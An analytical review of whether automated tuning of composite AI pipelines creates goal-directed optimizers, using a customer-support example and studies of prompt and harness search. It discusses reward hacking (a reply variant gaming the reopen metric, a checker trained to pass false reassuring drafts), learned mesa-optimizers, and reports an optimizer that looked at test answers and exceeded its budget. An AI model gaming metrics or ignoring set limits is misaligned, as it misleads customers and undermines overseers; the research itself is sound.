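Natural selection happens outside any single organism, and tuning the support pipeline is similar. The tuner, the program that compares variants, records scores and can try something new when they fall, while variant B only answers tickets. The goal-directed system may therefore be the loop made up of the tuner, the composite and the customers whose reactions the tuner measures. If so, the pressure towards closing tickets would be real, but it might disappear when the company switched the tuner off.

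### Developers, training systems and trained agents

Drexler separates three levels in reinforcement learning. Developers build a training system, the training system produces agents, and the agents perform tasks. Each level has its own implementation and its own implicit goals. The training system runs agents, records the results and computes better versions. The agents' rewards are not rewards to the training system, and the agents need not value them either. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, points in different games were not comparable, so researchers could not simply add up the scores and had to keep adjusting the rewards to make training work.

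In the support company, the manager, the nightly search and the four services are on different levels, and variant B's trick came from the search.

Drexler warns that developers can merge these levels. He imagines a learning system that can read and write to the internet and aims to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid. The support company would take a small step in that direction if it let the drafter rewrite its own prompt after seeing each day's scores. Engineers could then no longer switch off the tuner while leaving the drafter as it was.

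### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, distinguishes two kinds of optimization in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one, so trying a bad option does little harm. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile steering by its sensors, gets only one path and cannot go back to try another. People often build controllers by selection, for instance by training a robot's controller in simulation. A controller can also contain selection, as when a chess program searches many moves before playing one.

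Dropbox's search over past chats is selection, because trying a bad prompt only uses computing time. A live experiment is closer to control. Demski puts on the control side the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards when every trial yields a real reward. The same problem arises when a tuner shifts live customers between variants. The tuner detects reopened tickets, which the frozen drafter cannot do, and acts by changing which replies customers receive.

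### The loop as one system

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint considers whatever does the optimizing together with whatever it optimizes. He calls the whole an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate x:

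$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

where η is a small step size. If someone changes x from 1 to 3 halfway through, the program still arrives at about 1.414.

Suppose an engineer deletes variant B's paragraph about the form. If the tuner later runs and tries the paragraph again, the score rises and the tuner restores it. If the tuner is off, the paragraph stays deleted. The pipeline therefore cannot correct this disturbance without the tuning loop.

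The tuning loop would not recover if the search program itself crashed, but it is easy to redirect, since the same search will produce a different result if given a new metric. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system without calling it a goal-directed agent. Drexler compares some tendencies of whole economies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light. Companies collectively acquire resources and improve technology without any single agent planning the overall result. The tuning loop may likewise find new ways to reach a high score without containing anything that plans.

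### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more exact test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

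$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe gets wider.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat behaves as before, so it fails the test for agency. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

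The one-click "reopen" button applies this test to the support pipeline. With the tuner off, the pipeline fails because it keeps sending customers the form. With the tuner on, the next run replaces B with A because the form no longer has the consequence that got it selected. B has dropped from 78% to about 70%, while A is still at 75%, so the loop passes and recovers (75 − 70)/(78 − 70), or about 63%, of the lost gain.

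Here the recovery also happens to help customers. If the tuner could choose a variant C that hid the button below a long signature and scored 77%, it would pick C.

Kenton and colleagues also show how cutting causal links can reveal what a system is adapting for. For example, the company could stop counting reopened tickets and instead phone customers to ask whether their problem is solved. If the tuner no longer responds to the button, the customers' silence mattered only as a way to raise the old score. The proofs assume that agents optimize perfectly and break ties consistently. A real tuner with noisy scores may switch variants by chance, so engineers would need to repeat the experiment.

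### Where to draw the boundary

Testing the components one at a time can give the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common training design in which an actor picks whichever action a critic rates highest, while the critic is trained only to predict the reward accurately. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, even though the actor and critic together do influence it. *Optimas*, the method that learns a local reward for each component, has a similar structure, since each component is tuned to raise a prediction of the final score.

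Keeping the tuner away from live customers doesn't necessarily break the loop either. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a recommender maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its users, not their actual clicks. If developers built the model from past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the recommender's policy. The support company would have the same problem if it scored drafts with a model that predicts reopened tickets and kept retraining that model on recent tickets.

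*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) considers only the finished machine, not the process that created it. Its test is whether one can consistently interpret the machine's internal states as those of an agent solving a POMDP, a decision problem with incomplete information about a changing world. A frozen pipeline might pass. But even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts, so passing would be weak evidence of what the pipeline does to customers.

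The opposite danger is to keep enlarging the loop. When the search program stops, engineers can still edit prompts by hand, and when they stop, a rival with a higher resolution rate can take their customers. If every recovery counts as the work of some larger loop, no result could disprove the claim that the loop is the optimizer. Testing the claim requires specifying the loop and switching it off.

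### What a reward does to the trained system

Training on a score also does not necessarily produce a system whose goal is a high score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, including the REINFORCE method that YouTube used. When an agent is rewarded for putting trash in a can, its computations at that moment are mostly about trash, so training strengthens those computations.

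Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in view, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly observed in December 2025 that rival predictions about what trained AIs will want share the justification that an AI with any of those motivations would behave in ways that training favours.

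Turner's argument offers less protection than it might seem to. He expects capable agents to pursue things that accompanied the reward, such as tidy rooms. A drafter that had learned to keep customers quiet could therefore look for a way around the "reopen" button even if it didn't pursue the score. He also noted that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how a company would probably train a drafter today. Branwen disputes the general claim too, arguing in *When is reward ever the optimization target* that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

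### When selection produces a searcher

The main objection to locating the optimizer in the tuning process is that tuning can build another optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it searches for nothing even though a designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle. A trained network might do such a search, and its objective would then be whatever worked in training, which may differ from the objective the developers used. Switching off the tuner would leave that learned objective in place, and it alone would drive the network's behaviour.

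Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training might favour such a system. Let P be the total amount of optimization available in training, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible policies. Let N be the number of situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a system that can do x halvings of its own in each situation costs f(x), and training spreads the rest over all N situations. The best x maximizes

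$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and the total per situation is 5,000.5, only 0.01% more than the 5,000 for a system that does no search. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and the total per situation is 125, 25% more than the 100 without search.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that restricting tasks, as Drexler's services do, might make learned optimizers less likely. They also expect penalties on running time to discourage learned optimizers and penalties on program length to encourage them. Some features of the support pipeline favor learned search, since its tickets vary and its results depend on people, whose behavior it may help to model. But training usually improves a system in small steps, and a partly formed optimizer may score no better than none, which could keep training from producing a complete one.

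These are reasons to look for learned search, but they don't show that any particular pipeline contains it. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theory instead of examples, and noted that researchers had no precise general definition of an optimizer and little ability to detect one from a network's weights. Someone who thinks the tuning process is the optimizer can accept all this and ask for evidence in each case.

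Some of that evidence is easy to get in a composite, because the search may be in the code. Suppose the drafter writes ten replies, a second model predicts which is most likely to keep the ticket closed, and the pipeline sends that one. This composite searches for replies that score well on an explicit objective, and a tuner that can edit code could add the loop itself. Yet if the second model learned its predictions before the "reopen" button existed, it may keep choosing the form. Demski gives a reverse example, a thermostat, which corrects the temperature without searching through options. So engineers can't tell whether a composite will adapt just by checking whether it searches. They also have to freeze it, block the old route and see what it does.

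### Where the views predict different things

On both Drexler's view and the tuning-loop view, a frozen pipeline should lose its gain when someone blocks the old route. The views differ more about what happens while the tuner runs. Drexler treats tuning as one more bounded task, whereas on the tuning-loop view, tuning is the process that keeps finding new routes. The table shows what each view suggests on six disputed points.

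| Disputed point | The composite becomes an optimizer | Bounded tasks keep it bounded | The tuning loop is the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the search | Tuners change more and more of the product, and eventually build in planning | People keep defining what tuners may change | A wider reach gives the loop more routes, even if each version it produces is fixed |
| Component boundaries | They blur as joint training pays off | They mostly last, because tasks divide naturally and components lack outside information | They can last while the tuner works across them |
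| Time horizon | Components start to serve distant results | Behaviour stays within the period that the objective covers | Long-range effects enter through the tuner's metric |
| Amount of pressure | Enough of it produces a goal-directed composite | More of it narrows the system, if the objective is bounded and penalizes side effects | More of it fits the system to current conditions without making it adaptable |
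| Gaming | The composite invents new tricks in use | Penalties for side effects reduce it | The tuner finds the tricks, and the composite repeats them |
| After tuning stops | The composite finds another route to the metric | The composite continues its task and seeks no new route | Adaptation stops until tuning resumes |

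## What automated search over prompts, structure and code can change

Tuning can make the support pipeline routinely plan or retry only if an edit adds that behavior. A tuner that can rewrite the whole program has many more ways to do this than one that can only reword instructions. The methods in this section don't change the language models' weights. They differ in how much of the surrounding text and code they can edit, and in how much they learn from each failed run.

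### Choosing instructions and examples

DSPy's early optimizers could change the least. The developer writes the pipeline and fixes the order of its steps, and DSPy chooses the instruction and the few worked examples that each language model reads before its task. To find examples, it runs the whole pipeline on training tasks, keeps the runs that score well, and copies each component's input and output from those runs into that component's prompt.

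In the support pipeline, the classifier's examples would then come from tickets that stayed closed, whether or not it had sorted them correctly. If it sometimes labels a technical fault as a billing question, and customers who get a billing answer tend to give up, those tickets would stay closed and their wrong labels would become examples for it to copy. Even this modest kind of tuning can make a component worse at its own task.

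MIPRO, a DSPy optimizer from 2024, also has a language model write several candidate instructions for each component. If the classifier, drafter and checker each have ten candidate instructions and ten candidate sets of examples, there are 100 settings per component and a million combinations. MIPRO scores a small number of these, fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of the rest, and uses it to decide what to try next. Because it gets back only a score, it can learn that a combination works but has no information about why a run failed.

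### Passing criticism backwards

TextGrad, also from 2024, replaces the derivatives used in neural-network training with written criticism. A language model criticizes the final answer, then works back through the pipeline and describes how each earlier output should have been different. If a reply explains how to fix the wrong printer, the model criticizes the drafter's reply, then the wrong article the retriever fetched, and then the classifier's overly broad topic. Another call to the model uses this criticism to rewrite the instructions.

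TextGrad is named after gradients, but it has no counterpart to the theorem of Schulman and colleagues, which gives a direction that lowers the expected loss. TextGrad takes its direction from a language model's diagnosis of what went wrong, and the developer has to rerun the pipeline to learn whether that diagnosis was right.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA, from 2025, combines written diagnosis with selection among many candidates. It has to score different prompts on the same tickets, which the support company can't do with real customers, because each customer reacts only once and the result takes a week. Suppose the company instead has a language model play the customer and estimate the chance that the ticket stays closed. One round then goes like this:

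1. GEPA picks one of the sets of prompts it has kept, and one service to improve, here the drafter.
2. It runs the pipeline on a few tickets and records what every service wrote, the scores, and any comments from the grader.
3. A language model reads these records. It might conclude that the drafter offers three fixes at once, and that customers write back when the first one fails.
4. The model rewrites the drafter's prompt to ask for one fix and a way to tell whether it worked.
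5. GEPA runs the same tickets again. If the total score has risen, it scores the new prompts on a larger set of tickets and keeps them.

The choice of which prompts to build on depends on scores for individual tickets, as in this invented example:

| Prompts | Invoice | Login | Printer | Refund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One fix at a time | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
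| Shorter replies | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

A search that ranked candidates by average score would drop the original prompts first. GEPA keeps building on them because they are best on two tickets, and stops building on the shorter replies, which are best on none. This keeps approaches that work for some customers, and a later round may combine them. But it does not protect against a bad metric. If the simulated customer gives up on forms as real customers do, the same five steps could produce variant B.

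Agrawal and colleagues introduced GEPA in *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*. They reported that it outperformed GRPO, a common method of training a language model's weights by reward, with far fewer rollouts. A likely reason is that GRPO reduces each rollout to a number, whereas GEPA's reflection step can use everything the services wrote. The comparison is about learning from a limited number of rollouts. With many more, training the weights may teach a model things that no prompt can.

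### From network designs to agent code

Search over structure is older than language models. In neural architecture search, a program proposes a neural network design, trains the network, measures its accuracy and uses the result to choose the next design. In 2019 this was the leading example of AutoML, the automation of machine-learning engineering, and people supplied the list of building blocks it used.

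ADAS, from 2024, replaced the list of building blocks with a programming language. A language model writes a new agent as code, a test scores it, and the result goes into an archive that the model reads before writing the next agent. AFlow, also from 2024, arranges candidate workflows in a tree, where each is a rewrite of the one above it, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which to extend.

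AFlow could still make only a fairly narrow range of changes. *HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its search as rewiring a fixed set of operations while leaving the tools, the handling of stored information and the main execution loop unchanged. In the support pipeline, AFlow could add a second drafter and a vote between the two drafts, but it could not change what the retriever's search tool returns or what happens when that tool fails.

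### Search over the whole harness

*Meta-Harness* removes most of these limits. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, rewrite the entire harness. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, searches a folder containing the source code, scores and full execution records of every earlier candidate harness. It forms a theory about why candidates failed and writes new ones. A separate program scores them and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

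The main difference from GEPA is the amount of evidence. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation gives GEPA about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. In their own largest setting, one evaluation produces up to 10 million. The coding agent can't read all of that, but in one run it opened a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between old code and execution records.

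To test whether the records mattered, the researchers repeated a text-classification search with less information. With only code and scores, the best candidate got 41.3% on the tasks used for the search. Adding written summaries of the runs gave 38.7%, and full records gave 56.7%. With the same number of evaluations, GEPA's best candidate got 40.2%, below the 44.2% from sampling candidates independently. GEPA was designed for a different kind of task, optimizing prompts and short pipelines.

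HarnessFlow adds AFlow's tree to this kind of search. Each node is a complete harness, and a coding agent can change any part of it. The search considers the five highest-scoring harnesses and picks harness i to rewrite with probability

$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} + \varepsilon\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}$$

where q is a harness's score, d is how many times the search has already rewritten it, and τ sets how strongly the first term favours high scores. Hong and colleagues set ε to 0.35.

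Suppose the search has to choose between variant B, which scores 0.78 and has had three rewrites, and variant A, which scores 0.75 and has had none. With τ at 0.02, the search would pick B 82% of the time if it used only the first term. With the full formula, it picks B about 60% of the time and A about 40%, so it still often chooses A, which solves more problems. But at the end the search returns whichever harness scored highest, and that could still be a descendant of B.

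Exploring less-developed harnesses as well as high-scoring ones seems to help. On three benchmarks, the search averaged 79.3% when it did both, compared with 73.9% when it followed scores alone and 73.7% when it only favoured harnesses with few rewrites.

### How much a wider search gains

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison of narrow and wide searches. The researchers, at Scale AI, asked coding agents to improve simple agents built on GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model. They ran each search three times, with up to eight evaluations per run. One version could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters, while another could edit all the code. They also ran GEPA on the same parts as the restricted version.

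| Task | Start | GEPA | Prompts and parameters | All code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (multi-step research) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| TAU-Bench Retail (serving shop customers) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MATH | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

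The two narrow searches reached the same average by different methods, which suggests that they were limited by what they could edit. But access to all the code was not enough by itself, since Claude Code without VeRO's tools had that access and averaged only 0.53. The winning version had tools for reading past results, could hand work to sub-agents, and had a library of common agent designs.

The retail task is the closest to the support pipeline, and the wide search had its largest advantage over the narrow ones there. Retail was also the only task where results kept improving up to the largest budget tested, 32 evaluations.

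Stronger coding agents do better as optimizers. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) compared five recent models on four tasks, in 111 scored runs. Each optimizer could make four full passes through each of two sets of cases, and never saw the test cases that determined its final score. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each search achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}$$

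On questions about office documents, Claude Opus 5 reached a g of 0.63, while GPT-5.6 Terra reached 0.14 with the same coding tools. Across five successive GPT releases, g on this task rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Automated search can therefore do more even when the search method stays the same, because the model proposing the edits is improving.

The same benchmark includes scores for existing harnesses that engineers had built by hand. Converting the best average g on each task back into an ordinary score gives this comparison:

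| Task | Starting harness | Best search result | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (documents) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GAIA | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The third column slightly overstates the searches' results because it reports the best of several optimizers, picked after the results were known. Even so, the searches mostly ended up near designs that people already had. The starting harnesses were deliberately simple, and the GAIA one did not work at all, so much of the gain came from catching up with existing designs.

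HarnessFlow reports a larger lead over existing designs. With 15 attempts per benchmark, it raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 58.6% to 69.5%. Meta-Harness got 65.5% with the same coding agent and budget, and Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent, got 64.8% with the same underlying model. Hong and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves. They ran each finished harness five times, which shows how much its score varies but not how much the result would change if somebody repeated the search.

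### Which edits raised the scores

Prompt edits are the most common, but not necessarily the most useful. In *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues found that coding agents edited prompts more than half the time after the first round of changes. The variety of edits also fell sharply, apparently because the agents went back to rewording prompts when more ambitious changes failed.

Newer optimizers seem to make a wider range of changes. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, at least 17 of 20 runs on every task changed the control loop, the code that decides what happens next and when to stop. Most runs also changed how many turns the agent could take. On all four tasks, optimizers that tried more of eight predefined kinds of change tended to achieve larger gains. Ursekar and colleagues caution that these optimizers also made more changes overall, so the variety of changes may not be the cause.

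Individual searches give a better idea of why an edit works. Lee and colleagues describe a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It started from a strong hand-built harness. The first two candidates each combined bug fixes with new instructions about cleaning up files, and both scored worse than the original. The coding agent compared them and concluded that the instructions were making the harness's agent delete things it still needed. Removing the instructions recovered most of the loss, but three further changes to the prompts and the control flow also failed.

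The seventh candidate changed none of that. Before the task began, it ran one command to list the available files, programming languages and memory, and put the result in the first prompt. This saved the agent two to four turns of looking around. The final harness passed 76.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built one. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so part of this small gain could be overfitting.

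Bug fixes can matter less than they appear to. In a separate *VeRO* experiment on the same benchmark, two of three searches found and repaired a fault that had crashed 11 tasks, but only three of those tasks passed after one search and one after the other. The rest failed in other ways. The third search left that fault in place, shortened the prompts and tool descriptions, and did best, with 33 tasks passed, up from 27. Each search also broke six or seven tasks that had worked before.

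HarnessFlow's best result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, came from four successive additions to the harness: retrieving information from the project's history, handling differences between Python versions, looking up specific functions and variables, and compressing large code changes before submission. The validation score rose from 67.6% to 79.2%. Hong and colleagues point out that these scores are for the accumulated harness, so they don't show how much each addition contributed.

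Results differ on how much optimizers gain from reading execution records. The Meta-Harness experiment found a large benefit. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, optimizers that spent more of their effort reading evaluation output tended to gain less, and optimizers requested the detailed records in only 7 of 111 runs. The Meta-Harness result is stronger evidence for its own task, because Lee and colleagues removed the records and kept the rest of the search the same. In the benchmark, optimizers always had a summary of which cases had failed, and poor progress may have led some of them to read more.

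### Memory, retries, planning and self-checking

Some searches added self-checking that nobody had asked for. In the text-classification experiment, Meta-Harness wrote a harness that has the model make a first guess, then uses that guess to retrieve five past examples that support it and five that have other labels. The model sees this evidence for and against its guess and is asked to keep or change its answer.

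This design needed the least text of any on the final shortlist, but it scored lower on the test tasks (40.1%) than a harness that used a single call with better-chosen examples (48.6%). Both designs store past examples, but memory was already part of the task and of some of the hand-written harnesses the search started from.

It is less clear where other additions came from. One *VeRO* search produced an agent with aggressive retries and several rounds of verification. It answered more factual questions correctly but took four times as long. The original agent already retried failed web searches and had a tool for judging its own work, so the search extended existing features. In other runs, the optimizer had a library of designs that suggested adding "verification steps" and "retry logic".

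HarnessFlow also gives its coding agent a library of ready-made code for memory, verification, self-review and recovery from errors. On TAU2-bench, where an agent helps a simulated user, its best harness gained a review of actions, a structured record of evidence, and code for continuing to troubleshoot. These are close to the behaviours that tuning should produce according to the first view. When Hong and colleagues removed the library, the average gain on three benchmarks fell only from 10.3 points to 8.6, so most of the improvement did not depend on it. The scores are not enough to tell whether the coding agent then wrote the same mechanisms itself or found different ones.

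The evidence is weakest for planning. The edits these papers highlight include checks, retries, warnings about repeated commands and better retrieval, but no new component that makes long-range plans. The underlying model may still plan within its own answers, and a harness that allows more turns gives it more opportunity to do so.

The fact that nobody specified a feature is also less significant here than in natural selection, because the proposer is a language model trained on software and writing about software, including many retry loops and self-checks. When it adds one, it is probably reusing an engineering idea, and the test only determines whether the idea stays. This would explain why the results in *HarnessOpt-Bench* were so close to existing designs.

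The test also doesn't always favour more persistence. The best of the three *VeRO* searches on command-line tasks cut the agent's final checklist from ten lines to four. Another search added a multi-step verification tool that raised the score on GAIA by 5.8 percentage points but lowered it by 17.8 on SimpleQA, where the questions were simple and the extra steps interfered. Tuning will add self-checking where it raises scores on the tasks in the test, and may remove it elsewhere. These results give some support to the claim that long and varied tasks favour systems that find new routes, and to Drexler's expectation that tuning on narrow tasks removes what those tasks don't need.

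A retry is also a limited kind of persistence, because it responds only to failures that the composite can detect while it runs, such as an empty search result. None of the support services observes reopened tickets, so a tuner could add retries throughout the pipeline and the pipeline would still be unable to respond when the "reopen" button makes variant B stop working.

### What stays fixed when the weights are frozen

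*HarnessOpt-Bench* holds constant the models that the harness may call, the environment it works in, and the program that scores it. For the support pipeline, these would be the drafter's language model, the customers and the ticket system, and the seven-day metric. The search may rewrite everything else. In all these experiments, people still decided what the search could change, as Drexler expected, but they now let it change a whole program rather than choose from a short list of options.

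Whoever sets an optimizer's limits also has to enforce them. When Ursekar and colleagues gave an optimizer its limits only as written instructions, it looked at test answers and exceeded its budget, so VeRO enforces such limits in code.

Frozen weights limit performance on some tasks. In *VeRO*, scores on GPQA and MATH stayed almost flat whether the optimizer had 2 evaluations or 32, which Ursekar and colleagues attribute to the model's own abilities. Outside information can raise the limit. Meta-Harness gave models access to more than 500,000 solved mathematics problems and searched for the best way to retrieve useful ones. The resulting harness sorts each problem into one of four types and retrieves differently for each. It raised average accuracy on olympiad-level problems from 34.1% to 38.8% across five models, four of which had not been used in the search. An ordinary keyword search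 of the same collection achieved all but 1.3 points of that gain.

A harness can help models it was not tuned with, which suggests that some of what tuning finds is in the text and code. This transfer is unreliable, though. In *VeRO*, a retail harness tuned with GPT-4.1 mini raised the larger GPT-4.1's score by 24 percentage points, while a GAIA harness lowered Gemini Flash's score by 6 points.

A composite with frozen weights can still change its behavior from one ticket to the next, because a search over code can add a store of notes that the drafter reads and updates. If the company also gave the pipeline access to reopened tickets, the notes could record which replies had kept customers quiet, and the drafter could change its approach after the "reopen" button appeared, even with the tuner switched off. None of the searches here built this, but a coding agent could write it using the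 same mechanisms.

An engineer could at least find where the support pipeline's program stores past outcomes by reading its code. The harnesses that Meta-Harness found are between about 100 and 1,000 lines long, and Lee and colleagues note that crude shortcuts are easier to spot in code than in weights.

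## Whether joint training dissolves the boundaries between components

When a tuner can also change model weights, reading the code no longer reveals everything the tuner has changed. The support pipeline could keep its classifier, retriever, drafter and checker, connected exactly as before, while each model's behavior shifts to suit the others. On the first view, joint training would blur the boundaries between components in this way, while Drexler expects the boundaries to mostly last. A component has a boundary in this sense if it does an identifiable job using only the information the code passes to it, and its output would still make sense to a different component or to a person.

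### How one reward reaches several components

Some components pass numbers to the next one, and a small change in those numbers makes a small, calculable change in the final reward R. If the retriever outputs a list of numbers y, training can then apply the chain rule to a retriever parameter θ:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}$$

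The first factor gives the direction in which the retriever's output should have differed. The layers of a single neural network learn this way. In their survey of tuning methods, Lee and colleagues note that composite systems need other methods because their components are not differentiable. For instance, if the classifier passes on the word "billing", that output cannot be shifted slightly towards "login".

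For these connections, training can use the score-function estimator, the method behind the theorem of Schulman and colleagues. It needs only the final reward and the probability that each component gave to its own output. Let ρ be a rollout and p(ρ) its probability. Then

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_\rho R(\rho)\,\nabla p(\rho) = \sum_\rho p(\rho)\,R(\rho)\,\nabla \log p(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log p(\rho)\right]$$

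The middle step works because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. A rollout's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(\rho) = \log p_{\text{classifier}} + \log p_{\text{retriever}} + \log p_{\text{drafter}} + \log p_{\text{checker}} + \log p_{\text{customer}}$$

If the components have separate weights, each component's parameters appear in only one term. The classifier's update is therefore R times the gradient of the log-probability of the topic it chose, and the drafter's is R times the gradient of the log-probability of its reply. The customer's term has no trainable parameters, so its gradient is zero.

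The same R multiplies every component's update. R indicates whether the run went well or badly, but not whether a particular component's output was the reason.

### Four rollouts of one ticket

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, runs the composite several times on the same task and compares the results. Like GEPA, it would need a simulated customer here. Each rollout gets an "advantage", its reward r relative to the rest of the group:

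$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In this invented group, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Rollout | Articles found | Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | Clear, correct fix | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Irrelevant | Wrong fix | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Relevant | Confusing | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Irrelevant | Correct fix the drafter already knew | 1 | +1 |

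Training makes every output in rollouts 1 and 4 more probable and every output in rollouts 2 and 3 less probable. This reinforces retrieving useless articles in rollout 4 and discourages retrieving good ones in rollout 3. Over these four rollouts, the retriever gets no net push towards relevant articles.

More rollouts help if the articles affect whether tickets stay closed. Suppose tickets stay closed 70% of the time with relevant articles and 50% without, and the retriever finds relevant articles in half of its attempts. Rollouts with relevant articles then have an average advantage of about 0.2, while individual advantages are close to 1 in size. It takes about 20 such rollouts for the average advantage to be as large as its standard error.

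If the articles the retriever picks make no difference to the score, the training updates to the retriever cancel out on average, and it won't learn to find relevant articles however many rollouts are used. This is one way a component could become less useful outside the composite, since training does nothing to maintain its performance on its intended task if the metric doesn't reward it.

A checker could fare worse, because doing its job can lower the score. Suppose some drafts contain a false but reassuring statement, and 80% of tickets stay closed when the checker lets these drafts through, compared with 65% when it blocks them and sends the tickets to a human agent. Letting them through then has the higher average advantage, so GRPO trains the checker to do that, even though the code still contains a step named "checker".

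### Giving credit to the right component

Some methods try to measure what each component contributed. The 2025 survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* describes s3, which trains a search component for a frozen language model. The reward is the model's accuracy with the searcher's documents minus its accuracy with documents from an ordinary search. In rollout 4 the drafter already knew the answer, so the difference would be zero and the retriever would get no credit.

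*Optimas* does the same thing by comparing two outputs from one component. MAPoRL, one of the methods in the survey by Lee and colleagues, trains a verifier to give each language model in a debate an immediate reward for correctness. SiriuS, also in the survey, collects the dialogue from high-scoring runs and trains each model on its own part of it. On rollout 4, SiriuS would have the same problem as GRPO, because it would train a model to imitate the useless articles.

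The reward in s3 gives the searcher a distinct task again, which is to find documents that help one particular model. A document that a person would find helpful earns no reward if that model can already answer correctly without it.

### Training the modules of a language-model program

*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2026) adapted GRPO to composites and tested it on three programs. One sorts bank customers' messages by topic with a single module, so it only tests the method in the simplest case. In PAPILLON, one module removes personal details from a request before sending it to an outside model, and a second uses the outside model's answer to write the reply. In HoVer, one module writes search queries and another takes notes over four rounds to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.

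Ordinary GRPO compares different answers to the same prompt. In a composite, each module's prompt depends on the output of earlier modules. Ziems and colleagues therefore group calls by position, so that the second call to the note-taker in one rollout is compared with the second call in the others. Each call gets the reward of its whole rollout. Calls in the same group can have different inputs, so a note-taker may score well only because it received better search results.

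They trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with 12 rollouts per example and no separate scores for the modules. They compared this with MIPRO, the prompt optimizer described earlier, and with running MIPRO first and then training the weights. Averaged over the two models, the scores were:

| Method | Bank messages | PAPILLON | HoVer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
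| No tuning | 61.5 | 77.3 | 60.1 | 66.3 |
| Prompts only | 62.7 | 81.0 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Weights only | 64.3 | 83.6 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| Prompts, then weights | 66.4 | 83.8 | 69.9 | 73.4 |

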